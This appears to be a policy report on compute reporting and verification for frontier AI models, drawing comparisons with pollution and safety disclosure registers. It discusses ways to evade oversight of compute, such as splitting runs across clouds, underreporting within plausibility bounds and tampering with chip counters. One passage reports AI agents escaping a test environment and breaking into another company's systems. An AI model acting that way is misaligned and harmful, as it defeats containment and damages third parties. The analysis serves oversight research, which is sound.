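
| Case | Unit reported | Threshold | Recipient | What firms may withhold | Check on the figures | Effect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical released, by site | 25,000 lb made or processed, 10,000 lb otherwise used | EPA, states, public | A chemical's name | Mostly firms' own estimates | Releases fell about 43% in 11 years, share due to publicity unknown |
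| US greenhouse gas programme | Tons of CO₂ equivalent, by site | 25,000 tons a year | EPA, public | Most production data | Prescribed methods, automatic checks | Emission rate 7% lower at power plants, emissions 7.9% lower at factories |
| US mine safety | Citations, orders and deaths, by mine | Owner files with the SEC | SEC, public | Little, since the records were already public | Government inspectors write the records | Injuries 13% lower, coal output per hour 7.1% lower |
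| Chinese city ratings | Pollution data a city puts online | 25 cities picked at random | Public | Cities often left out part | A non-profit scores completeness | Fine particles 9.6% lower |
| EU pollutant register (German firms) | Emissions of 50 pollutants, by site | Set to capture 90% of emissions from larger sites | EU, public | – | – | No significant change in profits, pollution untested |
| Fracking fluids | Ingredients, by fracking job | Every job in states with a rule | Usually the FracFocus website | Any ingredient a firm calls secret, except in California and Colorado | Hardly any | Salt in streams 9–14% lower |
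| Stored chemicals (Tier II) | Amounts and locations, by site | 10,000 lb, or 500 lb and less for the most dangerous | State, local committee, fire department | Exact location on the site | – | None measured |
| EU data centre register | Energy, water and IT capacity, by site | 500 kW | Governments, European Commission | Every site figure | Plausibility tests | About 35% of estimated sites reported, effect on energy use unknown |
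| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Electricity use, by site | 1 MW | EIA | Every site figure | – | Not yet in force |
| US order of 2023 | Training plans and cluster capacity | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 a second | Commerce Department | Everything | None from outside | One survey, no published results |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, by model | 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk | AI Office, on request | The compute total | Provider's estimate, accurate to 30% | Too early to tell |
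| California's SB 53 | Safety documents, by model | 10^26 operations | Public | Whatever the developer redacts and justifies | – | Too early to tell |

### Patterns and exceptions

Researchers who could measure an effect usually found a modest one, between 7% and 14%. These figures are hard to compare because they refer to different things: emission rates, injuries, salt in rivers and dust in the air. Studies that find no effect are also harder to publish.

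The effect seems to depend on whether the figures reached someone who could act on them. US states used the toxics inventory to set goals, Chinese officials sent out more inspectors, and American factory managers studied their rivals' emissions. In the fracking states, campaigners seem to have been responsible for much of the effect. But people who can act on the figures don't always do so. The authorities in West, Texas, had the fertiliser depot's ammonium nitrate on file and did nothing about it.

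Nobody has found an effect from a register that only officials could see. This is weak evidence that such registers have no effect, because outsiders cannot easily study a secret register and only Tomar tested the question directly. Officials who read reports on ten companies might also behave differently from officials who receive 8,000 reports.

Firms withhold a lot of information when they judge their own secrecy claims. The best evidence comes from California, where fracking companies have hardly ever claimed secrecy since the state required them to report every ingredient.

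The cases in the table are weakest on checks. Mine inspectors write their own records, and air monitors and satellites tested the claims about Chinese cities, but nearly everywhere else firms supply their own figures. The toxics reports were still good enough to predict infant health, so self-reported data can help spot trends. It is less useful for deciding whether a company has passed a threshold, because a 10% error can change the answer.

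How much activity firms move outside a register's coverage depends on how easily they can move it. This leakage was small among American power plants and much larger near Chinese provincial borders. Computing is easier to move than a power plant or a factory.

### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

Computing operations are harmless in themselves, and what a developer can build with 10^26 of them changes every year, whereas a pound of mercury is as poisonous today as it was in 1988. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls compute a proxy for a model's capabilities and risks.

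Belfield's proposals assume that progress will keep coming largely from more compute, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken the case for them. In 2024 Belfield treated 10^26 FLOP as the size of a frontier training run. Two years later, most of Anthropic's new models were trained with less. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. California's legislators nevertheless fixed the threshold in the statute.

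Compute reporting would also involve far fewer companies than the facility laws do. Belfield thinks governments can concentrate on 5 to 10 companies, and the Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 to report. Yang and colleagues had about 2,000 power plants to compare, and even a sample of 50 Chinese cities gave noisy results. With eight developers, nobody will be able to show statistically that a compute register changed their behaviour, so its supporters should not promise to.

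On the other hand, an agency can carefully read every report from ten companies. With two people assigned to each company, it would need 20 staff, who could ask follow-up questions instead of relying on automatic warnings.

A more basic difference is that almost everyone wanted factories to release less. Few governments want less computing as such, and a fall in a developer's training compute may only mean that its algorithms have improved. Judging a register by whether its total fell would therefore reward companies for a change with no clear value. Some people do want a slowdown, though. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Regular reports with a separate figure for reinforcement learning would let officials test such claims.

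The likely reader of a compute figure is also a regulator rather than a neighbour, because regulators have to decide which models to test and when. In its comments on a US plan for AI, METR lists reporting of training runs above some scale among the measures the government should prepare for use if circumstances warrant.

Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that auditors can do much at present, because companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. This is a good objection to auditing safety in general, but a weaker one to auditing compute. An auditor can test a claim such as "This model took 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train", even if the figure is a weak guide to danger.

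Belfield proposes more than reporting. Companies would notify the government before a large run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually might need approval. Governments could make access to advanced chips conditional on taking part, which would worry a developer far more than the $10,000 fine that backed the 2023 order. But such a law would be a licensing system, and lawmakers should defend it as one.

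### How officials could check a compute report

No government has set up an independent way to check a company's compute figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 possible mechanisms and finds that the EU, the UK and Biden's order all relied on what developers or cloud companies chose to report. Ansari credits the order with showing that such reporting is feasible, but that conclusion seems too strong given that there was only one survey and its results were not published.

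Some partial checks can establish that a company has the chips, others that the chips were running, and a few that they were training a model.

Very few companies make advanced AI chips. Belfield counts one to three firms at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts high-end data centre AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A government could therefore give each of these AI chips an identity number and require sellers to report deliveries, without affecting the market for phones or laptops.

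Sales records give an upper limit on how much computing a company could do. A company that bought 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example could perform at most 6.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, nearly twelve times the example run. The records can disprove a claim that a company lacked the chips for a large run, but they cannot show how it used its chips. They also go out of date when owners resell chips or smugglers divert them, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under US export controls.

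**Power and grid records.** Utilities already meter large sites. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day in training. The example site would use about 4 million kWh a day, more than a thousand times as much, so its owner could hardly hide it from the grid operator. The operator would see a large, steady load, but that load could equally come from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms about training.

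Power records can still expose a large underreport. Suppose the company in the example reported only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold. Its chips would have averaged about 6% of their rated speed for 90 days, which would not be believable without evidence that they were also doing other work. But if officials accept anything above 20% as plausible, a company whose chips really averaged 35% could leave out about 40% of its computing operations without being caught.

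A data centre that generates its own power can be missing from the utility's records, but it still gives off heat. Infrared satellite images can show where a large data centre is and whether it is running, which would help officials find a company that never filed. They can't be used to check the figures a company reports.

**Billing records and workload classification.** Cloud companies record each customer's chip types, chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. Cloud companies could warn a regulator when a customer's chip-hours approached a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer can avoid the warning by splitting the work between several cloud companies, and no outside supplier keeps records on a developer that owns its chips.

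Classifiers can also guess from patterns of power and network use whether a job is training a model, and have done so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs, so nearly three-quarters of the flags are wrong. The flags still help, because checking 68 jobs is easier than checking 1,000. The bigger problem is that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their training.

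Belfield describes a proposal to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip answers too slowly, it may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. If 5% of the chips a company declared idle were secretly in use, testing 60 of the declared-idle chips at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time. The test works only on chips declared idle, since a chip doing declared work would also be slow, and the auditor needs a full list of chips to choose from.

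**Counters on the chips.** Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and power. Engineers designed them for debugging, and a dishonest owner could probably interfere with them through the chip's firmware. More ambitious designs would build in security from the start:

- Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip could each refuse to work once a permitted amount of computation had run out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Their weakness is that an attacker can reach them anywhere on the chip's surface.
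- A separate processor in a sealed case could watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Engineers could protect it more easily, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

O'Gara and colleagues, who base their paper on a 2024 workshop of hardware and policy researchers, think chips could also report their locations and their connections to each other. For example, encrypted links between chips could confirm the size of a cluster. They leave open how to stop a government from tampering with the hardware and how to protect the owner's trade secrets.

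None of these designs is close to use. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into service. If chip companies started in January 2027, secure counters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of hardware that nobody can break. That seems enough for a domestic law, because opening a sealed meter would give the regulator a reason to inspect.

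### A sample report

The form below is filled in for the hypothetical run described at the start, with 100,000 chips working for 90 days. The hardest case for the developer is one in which the run accounts for all the electricity in the year's report, so in this example the site opened on 3 October and did nothing else until 31 December. The split of compute between initial training and reinforcement learning is invented.

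| Field | Entry | Status | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, site operator, town | Names | Public | Company and planning records |
| IT capacity | 140 MW | Public | Grid connection agreement |
| Electricity used in the year | 363 GWh | Public | Utility meter, fuel records for on-site generators |
| Power usage effectiveness | 1.2 | Public | Separate meter for the computing equipment |
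| Training runs above 10^26 FLOP | One | Public | Compute total below |
| Names of the fields withheld | All those below | Public | The form itself |
| Chips | 100,000, rated at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers | Regulator-only | Sellers' delivery records, site visit |
| Dates of the run | 3 October to 31 December | Regulator-only | Meter readings, job log |
| Training compute | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP: 4.4 initial training, 1.0 reinforcement learning | Regulator-only | Chips × time × speed, compared with electricity |
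| Work on the same model elsewhere, including synthetic data | None | Regulator-only | Job logs at the developer's other sites |
| Parameters and training tokens | Typed into a tool | Verified and not retained | Tool multiplies them by 6 and compares the result with initial training |
| Job log | Every job, 216 million chip-hours in all | Verified and not retained | Inspector samples entries, total must match chips × hours |

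If the developer rents the site, the operator should fill in the electricity fields and the developer the compute fields, so that a false report would require both companies to lie consistently. The form includes a question about other sites because spreading training over many sites makes per-site thresholds less effective.

Parameters and tokens are the most sensitive entries because they reveal the most about how the model was made. For these, the form uses the same approach as EPA's inputs verification tool, which calculates a plant's emissions without keeping the inputs. The regulator keeps the total of 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and dividing it by 6 gives the product of parameters and tokens but not either number. The total fits a model with 1 trillion parameters and 73 trillion tokens, or one with 2 trillion and 37 trillion. If the parameter count leaked, however, anyone with the compute total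 could work out the tokens.

By contrast, hiding the chips' average speed from the regulator would be pointless, because anyone with the number of chips, the dates and the compute total can calculate the 35%. The IT capacity and the electricity are both public for the same reason. A rival could learn one of them from grid or planning records, so secrecy would mostly keep the figures from residents.

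The hardest choice is whether to publish the compute total. The fracking evidence suggests that publishing a single total gives away much less than publishing a recipe, but the public would get little from it in the first year. The regulator could reasonably keep the total confidential for a year or two and then publish it, when it would be less useful to rivals but still useful to researchers. A company should also have to give notice before a run starts. A report filed in January on a model trained in October comes too late for a regulator that wants to test the model before release.

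### What a rival could learn from the electricity figure

A rival who reads the public part of the form can turn the 363 GWh into 216 million chip-hours, as in the first worked example. At full rated speed, the chips would perform:

216 million × 3,600 × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

The run therefore took at most about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times the true figure. A rival could narrow this to the earlier range of 3.1 to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP by allowing for realistic chip speeds.

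This puts the developer at a disadvantage, because competitors learn roughly how much the company invested in one model. If they later see the model's test scores, they can make a crude guess at how efficient the company's methods are. But a range whose top is two and a half times its bottom does not reveal much about efficiency, and a competitor could estimate a similar upper limit from the site's power connection and opening date.

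The estimate also holds only if the site did nothing else. In a full year of operation the site would use about 1,470 GWh, and the ceiling would rise to 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The rival could not tell how much of that went to one model, to customers or to failed experiments. If legislators want to protect a developer in a site's opening year, they could let the operator combine that year's figure with the next year's. Residents would still get the figure, but later.

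For these reasons, annual electricity figures for named sites seem worth publishing. The case for publishing monthly or weekly figures is weaker, because a rival could use them to see when a long training run began and ended.

### Who may redact an outside review

The sample report assumes that a law decides who sees which field. In 2026 AI companies were making that decision themselves, and in the autumn their choices led to a public dispute.

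Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see such material and publish their evidence and conclusions. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic was an early test. It was heavily redacted, and METR could freely share only its highest-level conclusions about risk.

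In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge the evidence for themselves.

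Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing material could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

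Byrne's logic is sound. White's stated reason concerned competitors, who would not see a confidential copy unless someone leaked it. A leak is a real risk, and a committee of politicians may be worse at keeping secrets than a statistical agency whose staff can go to prison for disclosure. But that is a reason to choose the right official recipient, and Anthropic did not propose one.

OpenAI's arrangements drew a different complaint. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

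The assessors did win a right to talk about these limits. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that the group can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what the team expects to publish from its six-week stay. Both groups are studying how models behave, and neither describes checking compute as part of its job.

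An earlier investigation at OpenAI had much tighter terms. After the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

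Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access auditors need, using simulated audits of small models. More data and a more powerful auditing method helped more than access to the model's internals when estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. But internal access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped a model's real answer for another. These were audits of models, so the results may not apply to compute logs. They are still consistent with the checks described above, where outsiders can estimate the size of a run from electricity and chip sales but need the company's own records to catch a company that lies carefully.

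Voluntary reviews are unlikely to produce a public compute figure, because Anthropic has said it will not publish compute, and other developers have the same reason to hide it. A law could solve Byrne's problem while leaving the public report much as it is. Under the trade secret clause of the Toxics Release Inventory, a congressional committee can ask for a chemical's hidden name, which EPA already holds. If a regulator held the unredacted compute report on the same terms, a committee could read it without the developer's permission.
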